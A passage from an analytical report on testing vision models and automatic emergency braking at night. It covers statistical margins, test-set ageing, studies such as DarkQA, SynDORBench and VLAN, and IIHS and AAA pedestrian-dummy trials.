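| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measurements of spheres and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

The simple measurements did as well as the best models on views within coverage, and only the distant views showed that the measurements were much less reliable. A test set of night images could hide a weakness in the same way if its images all resembled the few night images in the training data.

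"Coverage" in this experiment refers to the cameras used to train the probes. The models may have seen similar views in pretraining, as Ding points out. There were only eight test scenes, and every view outside coverage also had an unfamiliar camera height for its direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from that of height. Results were also much less consistent for scanned household objects than for spheres. A developer could similarly split night images by their distance from the training data, but an outside auditor would have to measure distance from a public dataset.

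### How many images are enough

Suppose a model is right on a share p₁ of n₁ day images and p₂ of n₂ night images. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times this. With 90% by day, 80% at night and 500 images in each condition,

SE = √(0.9 · 0.1/500 + 0.8 · 0.2/500) = √0.0005 = 0.0224,

so the gap is 10 points, plus or minus about 4.4. With 50 images in each condition, the standard error is 0.0707 and the margin is about 14 points. The same 10-point gap could then easily be due to chance. Halving a margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 2 points would take about 2,400 per condition.

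Matched images can reduce the margin. Suppose the 500 day and night images are pairs that show the same scene, and the model is right only by day on 65 pairs and only at night on 15. The gap is still 50/500, or 10 points, but its standard error is now

√[(80/500 − 0.10²)/500] = 0.0173,

which gives a margin of 3.4 points.

Similar images reduce the effective size of a test set. If 500 night frames come from 25 cameras, 20 from each, and the model's results on two frames from the same camera have a correlation of 0.1, the set provides only as much information as 500/(1 + 19 · 0.1), or about 172, independent frames. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add cameras before adding more frames from the same cameras.

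*Focus Where It Counts* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model that describes scenes for people with low vision, starting with the most important objects. The researchers hand-picked 50 low-light images from each of three datasets and compared the results with those on the full test sets. On COCO images, a score from 0 to 1 for mentioning the right objects in the right order fell from 0.60 to 0.53. The results table gives no margins of error, but if scores for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin from the 50 images alone would be about 0.08, so the fall could be due to chance. On photographs taken by people with visual impairments, a version of the score that accepts similar words fell from 0.79 to 0.63, which is harder to attribute to chance.

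Both comparisons have other problems. The low-light images may show different scenes from the full test sets, and the correct answers came from other models, one of which ranked the objects in each picture by importance. If that model ranked objects badly in low-light images, the scores could fall even for good descriptions.

If the pictures in FOCUS are treated as independent, the margin of error for the night gap is at most about 3.4 points, given the subset sizes. ResNet50's 9-point drop is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but CLIP's true drop could still be 3 points, although its measured drop was 0.

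### How a test set ages

Once a test set is public, its images can end up in training data. ObjectNet's licence forbids using its images to adjust a model. Each image also has a red border one pixel wide, which users remove just before testing. Anyone who posts an image must keep the border so that people can recognise the image if it appears in a training set. This only helps if they can search the training set, and a developer who crops every picture may remove the border without noticing.

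Developers who want to keep test images out of their training data can filter for near-copies. Singla and colleagues rejected a new training image if it was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own training images typically are to its test images. This filter catches copies with small changes, but not a photograph of the same fox taken on another night.

A test set can also lose value if developers train on the condition it tests, even if none of its images leak. Kattakinda and Feizi trained the last layer of several networks on 70% of FOCUS and tested them on the rest. ViT-B/16 gained 40 points on pictures with one uncommon attribute and 56 points on those with two. Part of this gain may have come from learning which answers the test accepts, because the original networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most of which count as wrong for every picture in FOCUS.

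ObjectNet was harder to train for. Barbu and colleagues made a single exception to their rule against training on it, and trained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, and to 50% with 64. They take this as evidence that the difficulty comes from the random viewpoints and settings, not from a peculiar style of the images. Because they retrained only the last layer, these figures don't show how much a developer could gain by training the whole network on such pictures.

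Suppose a developer buys 50,000 night frames and the gap on a public night test disappears. The model may have become better at night, which is what the model's buyers want. But the test result is no longer good evidence of how the model handles other rarely photographed conditions, such as fog, for which the developer bought no frames. And if the new training frames came from the same parks as the test frames, the model may still fail at night in other parks.

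Barbu and colleagues suggest collecting ObjectNet again at regular intervals, which their automated system makes easier. "Let It Wag!" used recent photographs to limit overlap with training data, but this only works for models trained before those photographs appeared online. With a new set, a tester can check how much less useful the old one has become. If a current model scores 88% on the old night images and 80% on the new ones, either the old images have become too familiar or the new ones are harder. A model trained before the old set was published can help decide between these explanations. If it does equally well on both sets, the new images are probably no harder.

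## What night-time tests of vision models have found

A night-time test is most informative about training-data coverage when the tester knows how many night images the model has trained on. Hashemi and colleagues knew this for the last stage of training, fine-tuning, because they did it themselves. They compared their day-only animal detector with a version that was also trained on night frames.

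### Training with and without night images

Both versions learned from the same 3,176 day frames, of which 2,668 showed an animal and 508 were empty. The second version also learned from 3,702 night frames, of which 3,541 showed an animal and only 161 were empty. Hashemi and colleagues used the cameras' timestamps to sort the frames into day (10 a.m. to 6 p.m.) and night (11 p.m. to 4 a.m.), which leaves out dawn and dusk.

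They made the same comparison with two object detectors for driving. One was trained on 5,000 daytime pictures taken in clear weather, and the other on the same pictures plus 5,000 night pictures. Unlike most of the forest frames, the night driving pictures are in colour. The table shows F1 scores for the animal detectors and mean average precision for the driving detectors. "Converted" pictures are day pictures that an image generator turned into night scenes.

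| Task | Training images | Day | Converted to night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or empty | Day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Animal or empty | Day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |
| Driving | Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Driving | Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

Night training raised the animal detector's score at night from 0.07 to 0.45, which looks like strong evidence that missing coverage caused the failure. But F1 depends on how often a model answers "animal" as well as on whether it can tell the frames apart. With TP animals found, FP false alarms and FN missed animals,

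F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

Suppose half of the night test frames contain an animal, and a detector ignores the picture and answers "animal" on a random share q of the frames. It finds a share q of the animals and raises a false alarm on a share q of the empty frames, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + 2q). This is 0.07 if q is 4% and 0.44 if q is 40%. Two detectors that can't see animals at night at all could therefore get these two scores just because one answers "animal" ten times as often as the other. Guessing can't explain the day scores, because its F1 never exceeds 0.67.

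Hashemi and colleagues balanced animal and empty frames across the whole test set, so half is a reasonable guess for the share of night test frames that showed an animal. In the training data, about 96% of night frames showed an animal, so the detector could have learned to answer "animal" more readily in the dark. Hashemi and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training, but if they used one weight per class for the whole collection, animal frames still carried about 70% of the weight at night, compared with 36% by day. Separate night-time scores for animal and empty frames would show whether the detector favours "animal" in the dark.

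The driving result is smaller but easier to trust, because a detector can't raise its average precision much by reporting more objects at random. Training on night pictures raised average precision at night by 0.057, about a third of the day-only detector's gap between day and night. The test had no third detector trained on 10,000 day pictures, so some of the gain could come from having twice as many images. The extra images are unlikely to explain much of it, since the score by day did not rise.

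Hashemi and colleagues used the converted pictures only for testing. They fine-tuned a generator on real day and night pictures from each collection, then used it to convert day pictures to night while keeping the scene the same. On the converted pictures, all four models scored within 0.03 of their results on real night pictures. The conversion also helps rule out the possibility that night pictures are harder only because they show different scenes. The day-only animal detector's score fell from 0.71 to 0.10 after conversion, although the converted pictures should show the same animals in the same places.

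Adding converted frames to a test set can also change which model a tester would choose. On a test set of 864 day frames and only 100 night frames, the day-only animal detector scored slightly higher than the other detector (0.705 against 0.694). It scored lower when converted frames were added (0.591 against 0.642), as it did when the test set had more real night frames (0.603 against 0.645).

However, the generator must be trained on real night pictures of the right kind. When Hashemi and colleagues converted forest frames with the generator they had trained on driving pictures, the day-only detector scored 0.28 on the converted frames, about four times its score on real night frames.

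#### Fine-tuning a general model on night photographs

In *NightIQA*, Tian, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open general vision-language model, to judge the quality of night photographs. The model answers multiple-choice questions about what a photograph shows, what is wrong with it (such as noise, blur or poor exposure), where the fault is, and what caused it. The test has 1,078 questions about 816 photographs. They trained the model first on 6,769 pictures with artificial faults, then on 953 real night photographs of scenes not in the test.

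The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | What the photograph shows (99 questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on real photographs only | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on both | 87.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 86.9 | 80.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (closed) | 89.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini (closed) | 83.8 | 74.2 |
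| GPT-4o (closed) | 81.8 | 73.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 72.7 | 69.2 |

The fine-tuned model gained 17 points and overtook all six closed models that Tian and colleagues tested. Its lead over the next best model, Qwen3.5-397B, is only about five questions, which is too small to mean much. They also chose the version from the fourth of five passes through the training data because it had the best average on the benchmark. After the third pass, the model was still slightly behind Qwen3.5-397B.

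The 17-point gain is far too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence of better vision at night, because fine-tuning also taught the model how these annotators judge photographs, such as where "slight" blur ends and "moderate" blur begins. The largest gain was in naming and grading the faults, from 59.3% to 78.2%.

The questions about what a photograph shows are closer to ordinary recognition, and the model improved on them too. But every test photograph shows a night scene, so there is no daytime score for comparison. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy on the same kinds of questions about day photographs. If that copy scored nearly as well on the night test, most of the gain would have come from learning the task. Only the fine-tuning data is known, so Qwen3-VL-8B may also have been trained on many night photographs before then.

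### Lost information and missing coverage

Even the driving detector trained on night pictures scored 0.517 by day and only 0.411 at night. The night pictures may lack details that the detector needs, which no training data can restore. Or the details may be there, but the detector has not learned to use them, perhaps because it trained on too few night pictures.

Let A_day and A_night be a model's accuracy by day and at night on otherwise matched pictures, and C the highest accuracy that any method could reach on the night pictures. The gap then has two parts:

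A_day − A_night = (A_day − C) + (C − A_night).

The part in the first brackets is due to lost information, and the part in the second is due to information the model doesn't use. Nobody knows C, but if any method reaches accuracy B on the same night pictures, C is at least B. Suppose a model is right on 90% of day pictures and 60% of night pictures, and people are right on 75% of the same night pictures. Then at least 15 points of the model's 30-point drop are due to unused information. The other 15 remain unexplained, because some other method might do better than people.

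Human baselines, image enhancement and added night data can all show whether dark pictures contain information that a model isn't using. Enhancement software brightens a dark picture or removes noise before the model sees it. It can't recover anything about the scene that the dark picture doesn't contain, so if accuracy rises, the model wasn't using all the information in the original. Some enhancement software is itself a trained network, though, and may fill in details based on what such scenes usually look like.

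None of the three methods can prove that a picture has lost information. People may fail where a network succeeds, enhancement can damage a picture, and a model may need more night data than it got. If a model does not use information that is in the picture, the cause may be missing coverage in the training data, but it may also be a shortcut, wrong labels or the network's design. Only adding night data tests the role of training data directly.

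The other night-time studies tested existing models without retraining them. They can show that models fail in the dark, and sometimes that the images still contained usable information, but they can't show that the training data lacked night images.

### DarkQA and simulated darkness

*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on rooms at six levels of light. It used 3,911 views from 3D scans of 52 homes and about 9,400 questions generated by fixed rules. The models had to say, for example, what kind of room it was, whether there was a cushion, or which object was closest. Because the scans record what every object is and where it stands, the correct answers don't depend on anyone recognising things in a dark picture.

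To simulate darkness, Park and colleagues first converted each picture back into an estimate of the camera's raw sensor data. There they added four kinds of noise. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of light particles, read noise from the electronics, row noise from differences between lines of the sensor, and quantisation noise from rounding. They then reduced the exposure and converted the result back into an ordinary picture. If the exposure falls by E stops (each stop halves the light), a pixel with brightness x becomes

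x′ = 2^(−E) · x.

A reduction of E stops applies to the actual amount of light, but ordinary image files store roughly the 1/2.2 power of that amount on a scale from 0 to 255. Without noise, the highest possible pixel value after the reduction is therefore about 255 · 2^(−E/2.2).

The table shows how little of the scale remains at each level. Its last two columns come from a separate test, in which Park and colleagues applied the same darkening to OpenEQA, a set of open-ended questions about homes. Those columns give the scores, in percent, that another language model assigned to the answers.

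| Level | Light remaining | Brightest possible pixel | Effect of enhancement on accuracy in DarkQA | GPT-4o on OpenEQA | People on OpenEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | all | 255 | – | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| L1 | 1/4 | 136 | lower | – | – |
| L2 | 1/16 | 72 | lower | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| L3 | 1/64 | 39 | lower | – | – |
| L4 | 1/181 | 24 | higher | 66.8 | 50.7 |
| L5 | 1/512 | 15 | higher | – | – |

At L5, each colour has at most 16 brightness values left, from 0 to 15. Two surfaces that differed slightly in the original picture may now have the same value, and no model could then tell them apart by brightness. Noise hides further differences. All the models became less accurate as the light fell, and they lost more accuracy when the dark pictures were also noisy.

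The noise therefore has to be realistic. Park and colleagues checked their simulated noise against pairs of real photographs taken in good and poor light. On a measure of the difference between simulated and real noise, where 0 is a perfect match, reducing the brightness alone scored 14.8 and their full method scored 3.3.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model on DarkQA at every level. Several models scored about 30% to 35% at L4 and L5, close to the 33.35% expected from random guessing among the offered answers. Some models did worse at L5 than GPT-4 did when given the questions without the images.

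LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B seems to have taken the darkness for part of the scene. At L5, it answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, although black was right for only 15.0%. It called 67.0% of the rooms living rooms, when 32.4% were. It missed 89.36% of the objects that were present but reported only 4.96% of those that were absent. Lost information can't explain a score below that of a model without the picture, because a model can still guess the most likely answer when the picture contains nothing useful.

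The enhancement results also show that models left information unused. Brightening the pictures first with a network called DarkIR raised accuracy at L4 and L5, where the pictures are nearly black, though part of the gain could come from what DarkIR had learned in training about how lit scenes look. At L1 to L3, brightening lowered accuracy, probably because it damaged pictures on which the models already did fairly well. Enhancement never brought accuracy back to the level of well-lit pictures.

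On OpenEQA, people's score fell by 34 points as the pictures darkened from L0 to L4, while GPT-4o's fell by 8. GPT-4o could still answer two-thirds of the questions, but a tester who took human accuracy as the limit would have concluded that much of the information was gone. GPT-4o may have used differences in brightness too faint for people to see, and some of its answers may have been sensible guesses about what homes usually contain. Testers could get a fairer human baseline by letting people brighten the pictures.

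### SynDORBench and people seen from a distance

In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of darkness and distance. They rendered outdoor scenes with one person standing 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera, in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at midnight. They asked 17 vision-language models whether a person was visible, and compared the models with YOLO11x, a widely used object detector. They also made "night-vision" versions of the dark pictures by brightening them, removing noise and raising local contrast.

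Every picture contains a person, but at night that person may not be visible to a human viewer. People judged visibility in 2,000 sample pictures, and Yee and colleagues trained a classifier on those judgements to label the rest. The classifier used measurements such as the difference in brightness between the person and the background.

The table shows averages over the three distances. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "visible" and "not visible", here multiplied by 100.

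| Model | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Accuracy with night vision | Macro-F1 at night | Macro-F1 with night vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| Perception-LM-1B | 70.0 | 39.6 | 68.8 | 35.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 100.0 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
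| gemma-3n-E2B-it | 99.5 | 77.0 | 85.8 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | 99.5 | 78.8 | 83.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 |

No model reached an average macro-F1 of 80 at night, and Yee and colleagues conclude that all the vision-language models became "effectively non-operational" in the dark. That conclusion is too strong, because 80 is close to the best score anyone could expect on these labels. In validation, the classifier that produced the labels had a macro-F1 of only 83.55 against human judgements. Swapping predictions and labels doesn't change an F1 score, so the human judgements would also score about 84 against the classifier's labels. The best model averaged 71, which is 13 points lower. At 23 metres, where the two answers are more evenly balanced, gemma-3n-E4B-it did reach 81.

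The accuracy figures for day and night are not directly comparable either. By day, the correct answer always seems to be that a person is visible, so a model that always outputs "yes" would score 100%. At night, gemma-3-4b-it has 86% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 52, which suggests that it outputs "yes" nearly every time then too.

The results at close range are more informative. The scores of models that nearly always give the same answer suggest that about 92% of the night pictures taken at 5.4 metres are labelled as having a visible person. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 31% of these pictures. False alarms can account for at most about 8 of those percentage points, so it missed a person labelled as visible in at least about 23% of the pictures. Some labels are wrong, but probably not enough to account for all of these misses. People could see the person in most of these pictures, so lost information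 is unlikely to explain many of the errors.

The results with enhanced pictures support the same conclusion. Enhancement raised macro-F1 for 16 of the 18 models, by 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 26 for Perception-LM-1B. The night-vision process applies fixed operations, not a network trained on outdoor scenes, so it can't have added guesses about where people usually stand. If it started from the same stored night pictures that the models were given, the gains came from information in those pictures that the models hadn't used. Enhancement can also hurt a model that already reads dark pictures comparatively well, as with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which dropped 3.5 points.

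Distance alone can lower accuracy as much as darkness does. GPT-4o-mini's daytime accuracy fell from 99% at 5.4 metres to 74% at 23 metres, where each metre of the scene covers about 44 pixels.

### VLAN and equal scores by day and night

Not every study finds that models do worse at night. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models guide different users past obstacles such as traffic cones and low branches. The models choose movements for a drone and a four-legged robot, and write directions for a humanoid robot, a blind person and a wheelchair user. The score combines success at both tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. "Low vision" in the table refers to scenes with poor visibility.

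| Model | Day | Night | Low vision | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.260 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.195 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.127 |

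Four of the seven models scored higher at night than by day, and two more came within 0.013 of their daytime scores. All seven did worse at dusk. Hu and colleagues describe no fine-tuning, so the models probably did not learn to handle these night scenes from VLAN.

Hu and colleagues reconstructed real places from video and added obstacles and new routes, but they didn't compare the same routes by day and at night, so the night scenes may have had wider paths or simpler obstacles. Two older collections do match scenes. Dark Zurich (2019) has pictures of the same streets by day, at twilight and at night, and ACDC (2021) pairs each picture taken at night or in fog, rain or snow with one of the same place in normal conditions. ExDark (2019) has only low-light photographs. All three are old enough that current models may have trained on them.

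The test also uses only 100 of VLAN's 1,000 scenes. If the lighting is divided as in the full collection, about 47 of them are day scenes, 25 are night scenes and 13 are dusk scenes. If a model's score varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.10 for the difference between day and night, and 0.12 for the difference between day and dusk. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 0.033 at night and its loss of 0.063 at dusk could therefore both be chance. The fact that all seven models did worse at dusk adds only limited evidence, because they were all tested on the same few scenes, and a handful of difficult routes would lower every score.

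It is also unclear how much a model has to see to do the task. The information that Hu and colleagues prepare for the prompts includes the positions of the goal and the obstacle and the side on which to pass. For the humanoid robot, it also includes a label for whether the route is passable. Six models got this label right on 97% to 99% of routes, which would be surprising if they had to judge it from the pictures. On 40.4% of routes, Idefics3-8B moved the drone or the robot successfully but named the wrong obstacle. A test without pictures, like the one Park and colleagues ran with GPT-4, would show how much of the score depends on vision.

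Models may well still do well in some night scenes. A lit city street contains plenty of visible detail, and people often photograph such streets. CLIP also did no worse at night on the web photographs that Kattakinda and Feizi collected. VLAN's night scenes may be fairly bright too, because software can't reconstruct a place well from video that is almost black. The obstacles added to those scenes don't fully match the surrounding light, which could make a traffic cone easier to see at night than a real one would be. Testers should record how much light each scene has, since "night" can mean a lit street, a room with the lights off or an infrared frame.

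### Training at each level of light

Combining DarkQA's levels of darkness with Hashemi and colleagues' method of adding night images would help to separate errors caused by information lost in the dark from errors caused by a lack of dark images in the training data. A developer could fine-tune copies of one model on increasing numbers of dark images and test each copy at every level of darkness.

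Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 80% of well-lit pictures, 65% at L2 and 35% at L5. After training on 10,000 dark pictures, it reaches 78% at L2 and 40% at L5. If training another copy on 10,000 extra well-lit pictures doesn't improve its accuracy in the dark, a lack of dark training pictures accounts for at least 13 of the 15 percentage points lost at L2, but so far for only 5 of the 45 lost at L5.

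The other 40 points at L5 could still be due to too little training. If the score stays at 40% after 100,000 dark pictures, and other networks stop at about the same level, lost information becomes the more likely explanation. The developer would then do better to buy a more sensitive camera than more night images.

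## Pedestrian detection in the dark by production cars

Only a carmaker can retrain its pedestrian detector on dark images, but outside testers can record when the finished car warns the driver and when it brakes. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver doesn't react in time. Most systems use cameras, often with radar, and many now respond to pedestrians as well as other cars.

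How well cars detect pedestrians in the dark matters because about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American drivers' association AAA. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites earlier research in which pedestrian braking systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but brought no benefit on unlit roads at night.

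A test of a whole car gives less information than black-box access to its detector would, because a collision can result from a failure at any of four steps. The camera has to capture the pedestrian, the detector has to recognise a person, the software has to trigger the brakes, and the brakes have to stop the car in time.

### The IIHS clothing tests

Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. They drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore white clothing, black clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit or had street lighting of 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends.

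The table shows the average percentage by which each car slowed with its low beams on. The figures come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A car that stops before reaching the dummy scores 100%.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
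| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. Most figures in the table are averages of only about four runs, so one run without braking can lower a figure by 25 points. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% when the white-clothed dummy got more light may therefore be chance. The zeros for reflective strips are more reliable, because each car failed to slow at any of the three light levels, whichever side the dummy came from.

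Darkness explains part of the problem. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the speed reduction from 0% to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5. This doesn't show whether the cars lacked usable detail or their vision models were trained on too few night images, because more light both adds detail and makes images look more like daytime ones.

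A shortage of light can't explain the results with the strips. At 20 lux, adding strips to the black clothing took the CX-5 from 84% to 0% and the CR-V from 39% to 0%, although the strips only increase the light that returns to the car. If darkness were the whole cause, both cars should have done better. (In complete darkness the CR-V didn't slow for any outfit on low beams, so the strips couldn't have made it worse there.)

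Before this study, IIHS had given the CR-V an "advanced" rating for braking at night, one level below the Forester's "superior". The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating did not cover reflective clothing.

### Why the cars may have missed the strips

IIHS says it is not clear why the two cars struggled. Kidd and Spivey suggest the systems may have seen the strips on black clothing as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. They also suspect the standard requirements for test dummies encourage carmakers to design their systems too narrowly. They don't discuss training data, so what follows is inference.

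The detectors' training data may have included few people wearing reflective strips at night. Most pedestrians don't wear them, and the test outfit is unusual even for road workers, whose strips are normally on bright orange or yellow clothing. A detector could also have learned that bright patches in the dark are usually not people, because road signs, posts and traffic cones use the same kind of reflective material. More night pictures of people wearing strips could correct such a shortcut.

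The problem may instead start in the camera. Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, and very bright patches can make a camera reduce its exposure, which would hide the black clothing around them. This fits the results for the CR-V, which never slowed for the jacket or the strips. It fits the CX-5 less well, because on an unlit road it slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothing, and the jacket has a much larger reflective area than the strips.

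The software may also recognise a pedestrian but not brake. Carmakers have to keep cars from braking for things that aren't there, so a system may brake only if the camera detection has high confidence or the radar also detects something. Two of the three cars had radar, so at least one of the two that didn't brake when the strips were worn had it. Thin strips of cloth should hardly change a radar echo, which suggests that the radar signal alone wasn't enough to make that car brake.

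Further tests could separate these explanations:

| Test | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Put the strips on a stand beside a dummy in plain black | If the car stops braking for the dummy, glare or camera exposure is the likely cause |
| Replace the reflective strips with matt white ones in the same pattern, under street lighting | If the car still misses the dummy, the broken-up outline matters more than the brightness |
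| Record the car's warnings and, if the maker allows it, what its detector reports | If the detector reports a pedestrian and the car doesn't brake, the braking logic is at fault |
| Save the camera's pictures and show them to people and to other detectors | If they can find the dummy, the pictures contain enough information |
| Retrain one copy of the detector on night images of people with strips, and another on as many of people in plain clothing | If only the images with strips help, missing training images become the likely cause |

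An outsider with a test track can do the first two, but the last needs the maker's cooperation. The Forester's success shows that a production car can stop for this dummy in the dark, but its camera may be better than Honda's or Mazda's, so the other cars' pictures still need to be examined.

### AAA's comparison with 2019

In 2025, AAA tested newer versions of the four car models it had tested in 2019. A dummy walked across the path of a car travelling at 25 mph. The night runs had no street lighting, and the cars used low beams. In 2019, none of the four models gave a warning or braked in any of its four night runs. In 2025, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of the 20 night runs in which it wore ordinary clothing.

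Fortune (2022) reported an intermediate IIHS result in which more than half of 23 cars failed to detect a dummy at night or slowed too late.

AAA also dressed the dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that US road workers wear. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
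|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Over all four cars, high-visibility clothing made almost no difference at night (13 runs without a collision, against 12). But the Malibu avoided more collisions when the pedestrian wore it, while the Accord avoided fewer. The Accord braked in three runs with ordinary clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, a split this lopsided in the same direction would happen about one time in twelve, so the Accord's result is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing alongside the result for the CR-V, which is also a Honda and also failed to respond to pedestrians in reflective clothing.

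Kidd and Spivey had left open whether strips on brighter work clothing would cause the same failure. The Accord's result suggests that they can. But the Accord stopped for the high-visibility outfit every time by day, so any gap in its training data would have to involve reflective clothing at night.

AAA's measurements also show why a collision is a poor measure of detection. In two of the Malibu's night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, automatic braking began 8.8 and 8.9 metres away. In one run the car hit the dummy at 35 km/h, and in the other it stopped 1.2 metres short. The Malibu clearly reacted to something both times, but it braked much harder in the run where it stopped in time.

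The Tesla gave a warning in all five daytime runs with ordinary clothing but never braked automatically. AAA's driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, as the test procedure required, and the motor's braking was enough to avoid the dummy in three of the five runs. Someone who recorded only automatic braking would conclude that the Tesla couldn't detect pedestrians by day but could at night, when it braked automatically in every run.

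### What the improvement can be credited to

The rise from 0 of 16 runs to 12 of 20 is too large to be luck for these four car models, but it is weak evidence about cars in general. The four success rates in 2025 were 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%. Even if the models were a random sample, the margin of error on their average would be about 58 percentage points, but AAA chose them to match its earlier test.

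The tests also cannot show how much of the improvement came from training data. AAA notes that makers have changed both hardware and software since 2019. They may have added night images, fitted more sensitive cameras or better headlights, redesigned the detector, or made the software quicker to brake. Lowering the confidence required for braking would raise the success rate without any new images, but it would also cause more false alarms. Neither AAA nor IIHS ran trials with no pedestrian on the road, so their results wouldn't reveal any increase in false alarms.

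Better radar can't explain why the Tesla Model 3 went from no successes at night to four in five, because the car lost its forward radar in between. Tesla announced the removal in May 2021, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the car news site Electrek. The improvement could still have come from better cameras, more computing power, new software or more night images.

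Carmakers may also have tuned their systems to the tests. IIHS says that they are improving night-time braking in response to its ratings, which now emphasise it. If they did so partly by collecting pictures of standard dummies in the dark, detection could improve more for dummies than for people. A tester could check for this by varying the dummy's build, way of walking and clothes. Kidd and Spivey already recommend varying the clothes.

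A tester could separate the effects of software from those of hardware by running the same test on one car before and after a software update, with the same cameras and headlights. But an update can change the network, its training data and the braking rules all at once, and only the maker can change them one at a time.

### A federal rule for braking at night

US regulation, like these tests, is based on what a car does on a test track. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard that requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks* (2024) reports that the systems must detect pedestrians by day and at night. A maker can meet the standard without disclosing the images it used for training.

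The standard in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, defines ambient illumination as the light at the test surface, excluding the vehicle's own lights. This lets different testers reproduce the same level of darkness.

The standard also covers higher speeds than the IIHS and AAA tests. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives a limit of 45 mph for pedestrian braking. At a deceleration of 1 g, close to the hardest braking in AAA's tests, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 21 metres from 45 mph. At the higher speed, the detector has to recognise the pedestrian from much further away, where the person looks smaller and receives less light from the headlights.

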